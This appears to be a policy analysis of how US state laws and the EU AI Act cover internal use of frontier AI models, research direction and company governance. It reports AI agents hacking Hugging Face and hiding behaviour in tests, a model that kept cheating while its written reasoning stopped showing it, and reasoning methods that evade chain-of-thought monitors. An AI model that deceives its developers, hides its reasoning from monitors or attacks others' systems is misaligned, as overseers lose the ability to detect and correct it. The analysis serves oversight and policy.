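It is unclear whether a law that exempts research would also exempt using a model to write code for its successor, which is both practical work and research. The bill in Congress has a related gap. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights when the government asked, including for internal models. But its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only when the model left the developer's custody. A company that kept a model to itself could therefore ignore the government's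 requests without breaking the ban.

The laws also leave a gap because they check models at fixed points, while internal models keep changing. Suppose each day's retraining makes a model 1 percent better at some dangerous task. No single change looks important, but after 60 working days, roughly one quarter, the model is about 82 percent better, since 1.01^60 ≈ 1.82. The EU Code handles this better than the state laws. It requires companies to update their assessments when a model changes materially, for example when it gains new tools, but the company decides which changes are material.

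SB 53 also requires developers to explain in their frameworks when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Kwon and Casper treat this as a partial answer to the problem, but the clause refers only to the transparency reports that accompany a release, so no change to a model used only inside the company would require one, however large.

The last gap is that regulators have little information about what happens inside the company. They need information to know whether a law covers a model, but they can usually demand it only from companies they already know are covered. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. Summaries of risk assessments arrive earlier, but they leave out the underlying test results, and neither state law provides an independent way to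 check them. By comparison, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their plans for a clinical trial before it begins.

Kwon and Casper give several reasons why these gaps persist. A narrow exemption for research would burden harmless experiments, while a broad one would be easy to exploit. Companies have legitimate secrets that a regulator might leak. Competition also rewards the first company to use a powerful model, even with weak security.

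"Organization-wide risks and the reach of model-triggered AI laws" describes several options without recommending one. A law could apply to any system that does work the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria would target risk well but be hard to verify. A limit on the total computing power a model uses to answer questions would be easier to check, but would match risk less closely, since a model can use enormous amounts of computing power on harmless translation. Other options include continuous logs, new assessments when a dangerous ability appears, and confidential access to test results. A law triggered by training compute could include any of these.

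### What the states require

In all three states, two of the ten subjects in a large developer's framework concern internal use. One is assessing and managing catastrophic risk from that use. The other is reviewing assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

None of the three laws defines "extensively". Twenty researchers might give a model control of half the company's computing power, while 4,000 employees use a different model to edit emails. The first model deserves more attention even though it has fewer users. A company can choose its own definition in its framework, and would then have to follow it.

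In SB 53, "extensively" appears only in the item about reviewing a decision. The item about assessing and managing risk from internal use applies however little staff use the model, and so does the duty to send summaries to the state. Kwon and Casper describe extensive use as the threshold for the laws' duties on internal use, which makes the word's ambiguity look more damaging than it is.

That duty also has weaknesses. In California, developers send the summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on "another reasonable schedule", which they choose and report to the office in writing without needing its approval. A yearly schedule might be reasonable for a model that hardly changes, but under that schedule a company could train, use and replace a fast-changing model before its first summary was due.

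SB 53 asks for a summary of "any assessment", so read literally, a company that makes no assessment owes no summary. It would probably still break its duty to follow its own framework. For example, it would be breaking the law if its framework promised an assessment before each new internal use. But if the framework promised only one assessment a year, the company could comply with very few. SB 53 also doesn't require a company to tell the state that it made no assessments, so a state that received no summary might not know whether the company had nothing to send or had failed to send it.

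Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential channel for these summaries and for incident reports. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them. AGORA's text of SB 53 requires Cal OES to publish combined, anonymous information about critical safety incidents each year, but not about the summaries. The act also lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it doesn't expressly let them pass on the summaries. Kwon and Casper assume that officials can share the summaries, and other law might permit this.

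New York's duties are nearly identical, but they apply only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A model trained in Texas would be covered if the company also ran it in New York. It is less clear whether the model would be covered if an employee in a Manhattan office used it on servers outside the state.

### When the company must report deception or loss of control

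Companies do not have to report some of the most worrying things that could happen inside them. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death, bodily injury, or a catastrophe of the size the act defines. If a model took over much of a company's network, the company would not have to report it if staff regained control before anyone was hurt or the damage reached $1 billion.

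A model's deception is reportable, even without any injury, if it is aimed at subverting controls or monitoring, occurs outside a test designed to elicit it, and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last condition is the hardest to apply. A model that lies about a failed experiment probably doesn't meet it, but one that conceals an attempt to gain control of systems capable of a large cyberattack might. The developer has to make that judgment first, and if it decides that the risk hasn't materially increased, the state may never learn that the question came up.

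On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. This seems right for loss of control, since nobody was hurt, but deception is a closer question. OpenAI revealed in its report, published 16 days after the hearing, that agents had tried to conceal some of their behavior in internal tests. The exception for tests might not apply, because a test of hacking isn't necessarily designed to make a model deceive its developer. The state would still have had to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater chance of a catastrophe.

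The deadline also depends on how closely a company monitors its models, because California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Anyone can report an incident through the state's channel, so Hugging Face could itself have reported the attack. But Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had linked the agents to its own testing.

State Senator Scott Wiener called it a mistake that the law didn't cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Lawmakers could, for instance, require companies to report any loss of control in which a model attacks someone else's computers.

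The EU Code's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches has fewer conditions. The Hugging Face attack would very likely qualify if the EU's rules covered the models.

### Whether the EU covers a model that is never sold

The AI Act clearly covers a company's internal use of a systemic-risk model that it plans to sell in Europe. The dispute is about whether the Act also covers internal use of models that a company never intends to sell.

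The case against coverage starts with Article 2(1)(a). It applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. A model here is the trained network, while a system adds what people need to use it, such as an interface and tools. Under Article 3, a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, including for its "own use in the Union". It places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. On the ordinary meaning of these words, a company that lets its own staff use a model has not placed it on any market.

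The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Recital 97 goes further, stating that the duties on models should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights are not affected.

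Pistillo examines both sides and finds a stronger case for coverage than the ordinary meaning suggests. Staff usually use a system built around a model, and a company that supplies this system to its own staff in Europe puts it into service. Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The duties on models would then apply even though the company has sold nothing.

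Pistillo also considers a more direct argument that letting staff use a model for business itself counts as placing it on the market. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models partly support this reading, because their examples of placing a model on the market include one "used for internal processes". But this reading would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, and Pistillo finds it less persuasive.

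Both sides therefore rely on Recital 97, but a recital can't override the articles. Pistillo makes this point about a different recital, which might otherwise widen the research exemption. Opponents could use the same point against the argument from integration, since Article 2 seems to deliberately leave models out of "putting into service". Pistillo replies that excluding internal general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act would cover weaker internal systems while exempting the most capable ones. That is a good argument about the law's purpose, but lawmakers may have meant to regulate models more lightly than systems.

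Even if the recital's exception for internal processes is valid, it may not help frontier companies much. A model that writes code for a public chatbot could well be essential to providing that product, and a model that analyzes customers' conversations may affect their rights. A model that only trades shares with the company's own money is more likely to qualify for the exception. The Commission's example presumably refers to internal processes that fall outside the exception, since it would otherwise contradict the recital.

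The Act has two more exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. To interpret this, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which distinguishes research in controlled laboratory conditions from work on products. Training a small model to study how deception arises would probably count as scientific research, but using a model to make the next commercial model cheaper to train would not. Pistillo admits that the comparison has limits, since pure science can also be done on a large scale, as with particle accelerators. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes into service, but not the internal use that follows.

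Kwon and Casper also think that the Act covers most internal models, but they cite an earlier version of Pistillo's paper for this, so their agreement adds little independent support. Their account is also inconsistent. They accept that building a model into an internal system can count as placing it on the market, but they write that regulators would mainly see a company's general framework for internal-only systems, because detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market. If building a model into an internal system does count, the company would owe the detailed report for that model too.

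All of these arguments depend on where the system or its output is used. An American company that keeps a model from its European staff doesn't put it into service in the EU. The Act may still apply if someone in the EU uses the system's output, but nobody yet knows how courts would apply that rule to a company's internal research.

The AI Office may also learn about an internal model from a company's report on a model it sells. A signatory to the Code must broadly describe in that report how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so. Those other models could include internal ones.

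### One model from January to June

Suppose a company with $3 billion in revenue in 2026 uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model between January 4 and January 31, 2027. Staff in San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Dublin use it extensively from February 1 until June 30, and part of the system runs in each city. The company never releases the model and stores the weights after June 30.

California's framework duty applies to the model from the first day of training. Before February, the company has to carry out whatever review its framework promises for extensive internal use. It never has to publish a transparency report. SB 53 doesn't specify when each three-month period begins, but if the company sends the state summaries of any assessments at the end of each calendar quarter, they are due on March 31 and June 30. If it has chosen to send them every December, and that schedule counts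 as reasonable, the state may not learn of the model until more than five months after staff stopped using it.

New York has the same framework and summary duties, and requires the company to register by January 1. In 2027, Illinois requires a disclosure statement and summaries of any assessments. Its framework and audit duties begin in 2028, too late to affect how staff used the model, though the framework will have to cover the stored weights.

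If the company then discovers on April 12 that the model has deceived it in a way that meets all three conditions, it must report to New York by April 15 and to California by April 27. Illinois also requires a report. If the company finds only that the model escaped control without hurting anyone or causing enormous damage, it does not have to report to any of the three states.

Under EU rules, the company's duties depend on its plans. Suppose it has signed the Code and in January plans to sell the model in Europe. If it notifies the Commission on January 8, it has until February 5 to finalize its safety framework. It must assess the model's risks and protect the weights while staff are using the model. A detailed model report is due before launch, but the company never launches the model. The Act doesn't make clear what happens to the remaining duties once the company drops its plan to sell.

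If the company never meant to sell the model, the narrow reading of the Act never imposes any duties on the company for that model. On Pistillo's reading, the company places the model on the market when staff in Dublin start using it, so the detailed report is due by February 1. The company could avoid much of this uncertainty by denying Dublin staff access to the model, but European lawmakers probably would not have wanted that result.

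### Internal use under each law

| Law | Ordinary internal use | Deception that hurts nobody | Loss of control that hurts nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Describe and follow; send the state summaries of any assessments | Report within 15 days if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Nothing, unless it causes a catastrophe costing over $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in SB 53, but described in detail; register | As in SB 53, but within 72 hours | As in SB 53 |
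| SB 315, from 2027 | Summaries of any assessments; describe and follow from 2028 | Report under the same conditions as SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| EU AI Act and Code, for a model meant for the European market | Meet a standard for assessing and reducing risk, with criteria the company sets | Report if it is a serious incident; otherwise reassess if it undermines the case for safety | Report if it is a serious incident, such as a serious cybersecurity breach |
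| EU AI Act and Code, for a model never meant for sale | Disputed: the same standard on Pistillo's reading, nothing on the narrow one | Disputed | Disputed |

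## The direction of the company's research

Much of what unreleased models do inside an AI company is research toward the next model. The company decides how much of that research to hand over to AI, which methods to try, and how much computing power its safety researchers get. Any of these decisions can create a risk before anyone has trained a model large enough to trigger a law.

### How research choices create risk

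Automating AI research could start a feedback loop. Davidson (2026) breaks this loop into steps in *Updates from METR report*. A more capable model does more research work, which adds to the company's total research effort, which produces an even more capable model. The most important question is whether the loop would keep speeding up even if the company got no more chips.

Suppose the first doubling of a company's research ability takes 12 months. If each doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before, the second takes 9.6 months, the third takes about 7.7, and any number of doublings fits into 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months. If each takes 120 percent as long, the third takes more than 17 months. A modest difference in this ratio therefore determines whether progress keeps slowing or keeps accelerating, though a shortage of chips for experiments would probably end the acceleration at some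 point. A company could start this process without a large model of its own by renting a rival's.

Companies can also choose methods that make a model's reasoning harder to read. Many models write out their reasoning in words before answering, and monitors check this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intent. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) had a model feed its internal numbers back into itself instead of writing words, which leaves a monitor little to read. They used GPT-2, a 2019 model far below every legal threshold. Written reasoning can also become misleading by accident. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalized a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing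 about it.

The risk from neglecting safety research develops more slowly. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in 2024, after the team had broken up, that the team never received close to that amount, a shortfall that testing a model would not have revealed.

### The evidence on automated research

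In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work. This figure measures how long the agents ran rather than what they achieved, and OpenAI warned that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress from rising as fast.

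OpenAI's later post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October agents completed, without help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Results varied widely by type of task. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex tasks in writing inference code, which runs models for users.

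Doubling this rate matters more for long projects than for single tasks. If a project needs three such tasks in a row and their results are independent, the chance that agents complete all three unaided rises eightfold, from about 1 percent (0.23^3) to about 10 percent (0.46^3). People would still have to step in on about nine projects out of ten.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But on November 29, The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The October finding deserves more weight than a remark in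 an interview because it rested on a capability index that had risen at a steady rate, although the situation may have changed in between.

The closest outside look at any company comes from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative.

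These numbers matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for them. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that Anthropic will consider the threshold met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks it already has. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

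OpenAI has also published its pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training. One form of it, log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A lower value means better prediction. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed 13 OpenAI models and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. Since e^0.156 ≈ 1.17, the typical probability a model gives to the right text now rises by about 17 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent before.

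Ordinary human work and a late increase in scale, rather than automation, could explain the jump. A forum user in *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research paying off together. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes show no matching break in trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

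AI can speed up research considerably without being able to do all of it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen answers no, based on early results from a new test. AI is probably accelerating research at some companies, but nobody outside them can say by how much. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

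### What the state laws ask

None of the three state laws requires a company to say what it plans to research. They come closest when a large developer uses its frontier model internally to do research. The developer's framework must then cover catastrophic risk from that use, and the state receives summaries of any assessments. The definition of catastrophic risk also includes "development", so a careful company might discuss what its automated research could lead to. But the company could focus on whether the model might escape control while doing the research, and leave out what the research will produce.

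The laws could unintentionally affect the use of illegible reasoning. If a company's framework promises that staff will monitor the chain of thought of any model used internally, and the company then adopts a method that produces no readable chain of thought, it must either break its promise or publish a revised framework with a justification. A company that never mentioned such monitoring can change its method without telling anyone. The same is true of computing power for safety research, which the laws do not mention.

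A company could also put a threshold for research speed, like Anthropic's, into the framework it publishes under state law, and would then have to follow it. If it kept the threshold in a separate voluntary policy, that duty would not apply. New York's oversight office might also try to use regulations to ask about research plans.

The direction of research also affects which companies these laws cover. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier laws assumed companies would keep advancing by scaling up pretraining. A company that shifts toward heavier use of inference can therefore stay below the compute threshold even if it isn't trying to avoid the law.

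### What the EU Code and the AI Act ask

Under Measure 7.3, point 4 of the EU Code, a signatory's report on a model must broadly describe the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months. It must also describe how later versions and more advanced models may differ in capabilities and tendencies, and what new safeguards the signatory plans for them. The Code treats these plans as subject to change, so a company that changes them has not broken a commitment.

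Measure 7.5 covers advances that change the wider risk landscape. Its examples include scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models, new architectures that are much more efficient, techniques that make it easier to spread a training run across many sites, and chains of thought that are harder for people to read. A company may send its full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, but it must send the information under Measure 7.5 without delay. It may send the six-month outlook later, with the full report.

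Both measures depend on a report about a model that the company is placing on the market. Suppose a signatory releases a model on March 1, 2027. In April it starts testing illegible reasoning on tiny models, and in August it decides to build its next large model that way, for release in February 2028. The March report could not have mentioned the project. If the released model is still among the company's most capable on the market, an updated report is due by September 1 and should cover the new plan. But the company can skip that update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since March. In that case, the AI Office might not learn about the method until it reads the report on the finished model.

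The Code's rules on frameworks could reveal the direction of the company's research sooner. A signatory must reassess its framework if it is about to change how it develops models in a way that could foreseeably make their risks unacceptable. It must also estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. Both duties can apply before the next release, but the company judges whether a change is serious enough to require a reassessment. Samwald and colleagues give the AI Office access to the framework and its updates, but do not mention access to the reassessment.

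Companies that have not signed the Code have only the AI Act's general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Act exempts much research. Article 2(6) exempts work done solely for scientific research, which Kwon and Casper consider a narrow exemption. The exemption in Article 2(8), for work before release, is broader, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Under Recital 25, the Act should respect the freedom of science.

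The April experiments on tiny models would almost certainly fall under Article 2(8). Using a finished model to run those experiments is different, because the company may already have put that system into service, which again raises the dispute over whether the Act covers internal models. A decision to give safety researchers less computing power needs no exemption, because the Act has no rule about it. The Code, however, commits management to overseeing appropriate resources, including computing power, for staff who manage risk.

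The Code expects companies to assess risk throughout development, but Article 2(8) exempts development before release. Companies that have signed the Code have promised to do the assessments anyway, but a company that hasn't signed could try to cite the exemption to refuse questions about its early experiments.

### Whether the law should enter here

A government that can make a laboratory justify its research can also discourage research it dislikes. In the United States, requiring such justification could conflict with constitutional protection for speech. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was protected expression, but later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

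The research that a law would cover is also hard to define. Lorica asks what would count as AI-driven self-improvement, and any definition has to distinguish an assistant that completes lines of code from one that designs experiments. A rule based on running time would be easy to check, but OpenAI's agents overtook its human researchers on that measure around June 2026, and that did not in itself make the work more dangerous.

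Restrictions could also have large downsides. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could work on alignment and help defend critical infrastructure. A ban on automated AI research would stop this work too. But OpenAI does not conclude that fast self-improvement is desirable, and admits it does not yet know how to reach full automation safely.

The case for acting early is that a company's research determines many of a model's risks long before release. Once a company has spent heavily on training a model whose reasoning nobody can read, it will be reluctant to start again. Kwon and Casper similarly argue that internal use shapes the pace and direction of later products. Discoveries are also harder to withdraw than products, because the researchers who made them still know how they work.

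OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that rules about one model may do little to slow a company's research. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good results, fell by 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. By these figures, Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in these workloads, and the total fell by only about 2 percent. The restrictions may still have made Astra safer, which was their purpose.

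There are precedents for regulating experiments themselves. From 2014 to 2017, the US government paused funding for certain studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. That pause worked through public grants, which the leading AI companies do not need.

A duty to report would avoid much of the harm that critics fear. If a definition is too broad, a ban can end a useful project, while a reporting rule creates some paperwork for the company. OpenAI says that AI companies should have to track their progress toward self-improvement publicly, and Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wanted mandatory safety rules. Public reports would reveal some research secrets, as Anthropic's redactions show, so the more sensitive details would have to go to a regulator in confidence.

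### The proposal for common limits

On November 30, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for comparing companies by how well their models predict text. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage. Pachocki expects that when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, models will gain major new capabilities and current methods of checking whether they are aligned will work even less well. Under the proposal, companies would stop at an agreed limit until they reached a concrete milestone,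 such as developing a successor to monitors that read the chain of thought.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but objected to using pretraining loss as the only measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning. In the figures reported in 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

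Kaplan also thinks companies could easily evade the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so one Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, because −ln *p* grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. An auditor would notice this change but might miss a subtler one.

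Comparing companies' models is difficult even if nobody cheats, because models split text into different pieces, called tokens. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.4. A model that splits the word into two tokens averages 0.7 per token, while one that splits it into four averages 0.35 and looks more advanced. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models too close to the limit. Measuring the loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove this particular distortion.

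Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

The proposal would still measure models. Lorica (2026), summarizing Kaplan's reply in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that a company at the limit could keep looking for better training methods. Larsen and colleagues expect these unused methods to accumulate, which would let a company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, advance very quickly. They still support the proposal because it would gain time, but they would prefer it to limit research on pretraining methods as well. Kaplan suggests tracking models' overall capabilities after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds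 up AI research. Only the last would measure the company's research directly.

The proposal does not legally bind any company. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Altman linked the proposal to an accord with the White House in which AI companies agreed to develop safety standards. A large developer could make the limit enforceable in California by writing it into its framework, but could later remove the limit by revising the framework.

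### Research choices under each law

| Law | Automating AI research | Making reasoning harder to read | Giving safety research little computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Describe and follow for risk from a frontier model's internal use; summaries of any assessments | Nothing, unless the framework promises readable reasoning | Nothing, unless the framework promises a share |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in SB 53, but described in detail | As in SB 53, unless regulations add a duty | As in SB 53, unless regulations add a duty |
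| SB 315 | Summaries of any assessments from 2027; describe and follow from 2028 | As in SB 53, from 2028 | As in SB 53, from 2028 |
| EU Code | Report planned use of AI in development, in a report on a marketed model | Report if it changes the risk landscape, in a report on a marketed model; possibly reassess the framework earlier | Oversee appropriate resources for risk staff, with no fixed share |
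| EU AI Act, for companies outside the Code | No duty to disclose plans; early research is largely exempt | No specific duty before release; assess the finished model's risks | Nothing specific |

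## Corporate governance and safety culture

A company will keep to a limit it sets on its own research only if someone inside can overrule the people who want to go faster. Corporate governance is the set of rules for who may approve a decision, stop it, or replace the people who made it. Safety culture is less formal and consists of what staff expect to happen when they raise a problem, such as whether a manager will look into it or stop inviting them to meetings. Even if a committee has the power to halt a release, staff may not tell it about problems.

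### The loss of Columbia

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers who saw the strike on film asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers turned down the requests or let them lapse. On February 1, the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

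The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003) put as much blame on NASA's organization as on the foam that struck the shuttle's wing. Shuttle program managers were responsible for schedule and budget as well as safety, and the safety staff depended on the program for funding. Nobody outside the program had both the knowledge and the authority to insist on pictures of the wing during the flight. The board recommended an independent technical authority to control safety requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

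The safety culture failed too. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem. Engineers found they had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, instead of the usual requirement to prove it safe. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email warning of grave hazards but never sent it because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads, so an independent authority could not have acted on it.

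Inquiries like this one follow an accident, so they can't show how many badly run organizations never have one. NASA flew 87 successful shuttle missions between the Challenger disaster in 1986 and the loss of Columbia.

### What safety surveys predict

Surveys across many workplaces avoid this problem. Researchers ask workers to rate statements about how their managers treat safety, and call the result the "safety climate". *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of earlier studies and found a correlation of −0.39 between a group's shared safety climate and its accidents and injuries. The correlation was only −0.14 for one person's own view of the climate.

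Part of the link between safety climate and injuries may come from injuries affecting the ratings, since people who have just seen a colleague get hurt will probably rate their workplace's safety lower. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) found a correlation of −0.24 between an organization's safety climate and later injuries, and a correlation of −0.29 between injuries and the climate workers later reported. Workers' view of management's commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor of injuries.

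A correlation of −0.24 is modest. If climate scores and injury rates both follow a bell curve, a workplace in the worse half for climate has about a 58 percent chance of being in the worse half for injuries, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

This research would be hard to repeat on AI companies. A study would need roughly 130 companies for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of that size, and only a handful train frontier models. The studies also mostly count ordinary injuries, which may have different causes from catastrophes. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, an independent panel led by James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had wrongly taken falling injury rates at its American refineries as a sign that it was controlling the risk of explosions. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating a fall in customer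 complaints as evidence that its model weights are secure.

The finding about management probably applies to AI companies better than the numbers do. These companies depend on their own staff to notice a tampered monitor or a rushed test, and staff who think their managers don't care have little reason to report it.

### OpenAI's foundation and its conditions

In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, but could not keep the company running without him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Within five days, Altman had returned and most of the directors had agreed to step down.

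In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the shares and the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Because state attorneys general supervise charities, OpenAI needed Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California not to object. Both announced on October 28, 2025, that they would not, subject to conditions:

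- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission and not investors' returns.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may observe the company's board meetings.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

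This arrangement comes fairly close to what the Columbia board wanted, because the committee has real authority and sits outside the business. But at the time of the restructuring, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the conditions gave the foundation a year to have at least two who did not. On a board of eight, those two could still be outvoted six to two. The conditions mention halting a release but not, expressly, halting a training run or the internal use of a model, which can be dangerous months before release.

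### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic became a public company in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in total. The shares gave these investors very little control over the company.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell the shares, describes how control is divided between two bodies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

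Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, described the share that gives the founders a joint vote. That vote won't shrink if the company issues more stock or if the founders each give away 80 percent of their equity, as they have promised. If most of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. It disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days.

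The arrangement protects the founders from investors who want faster releases. It also protects them from investors who think they are being reckless.

Only the trust could then overrule Anthropic's managers, and only indirectly. Suppose the managers want to release a model next week and the trustees think it is unsafe. The trustees can't vote on the release, so they would have to persuade the directors they elected to stop it, or replace them with people who would, and a week may not be long enough.

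A vacancy can also leave the trust without a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the board had seven seats in early October, before the filing. The trust had the right to fill four of them, but one of those four was vacant, so the other three directors could tie with the trust's three. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, would then have cast the deciding vote. The post also notes that the agreement governing the trust was not public.

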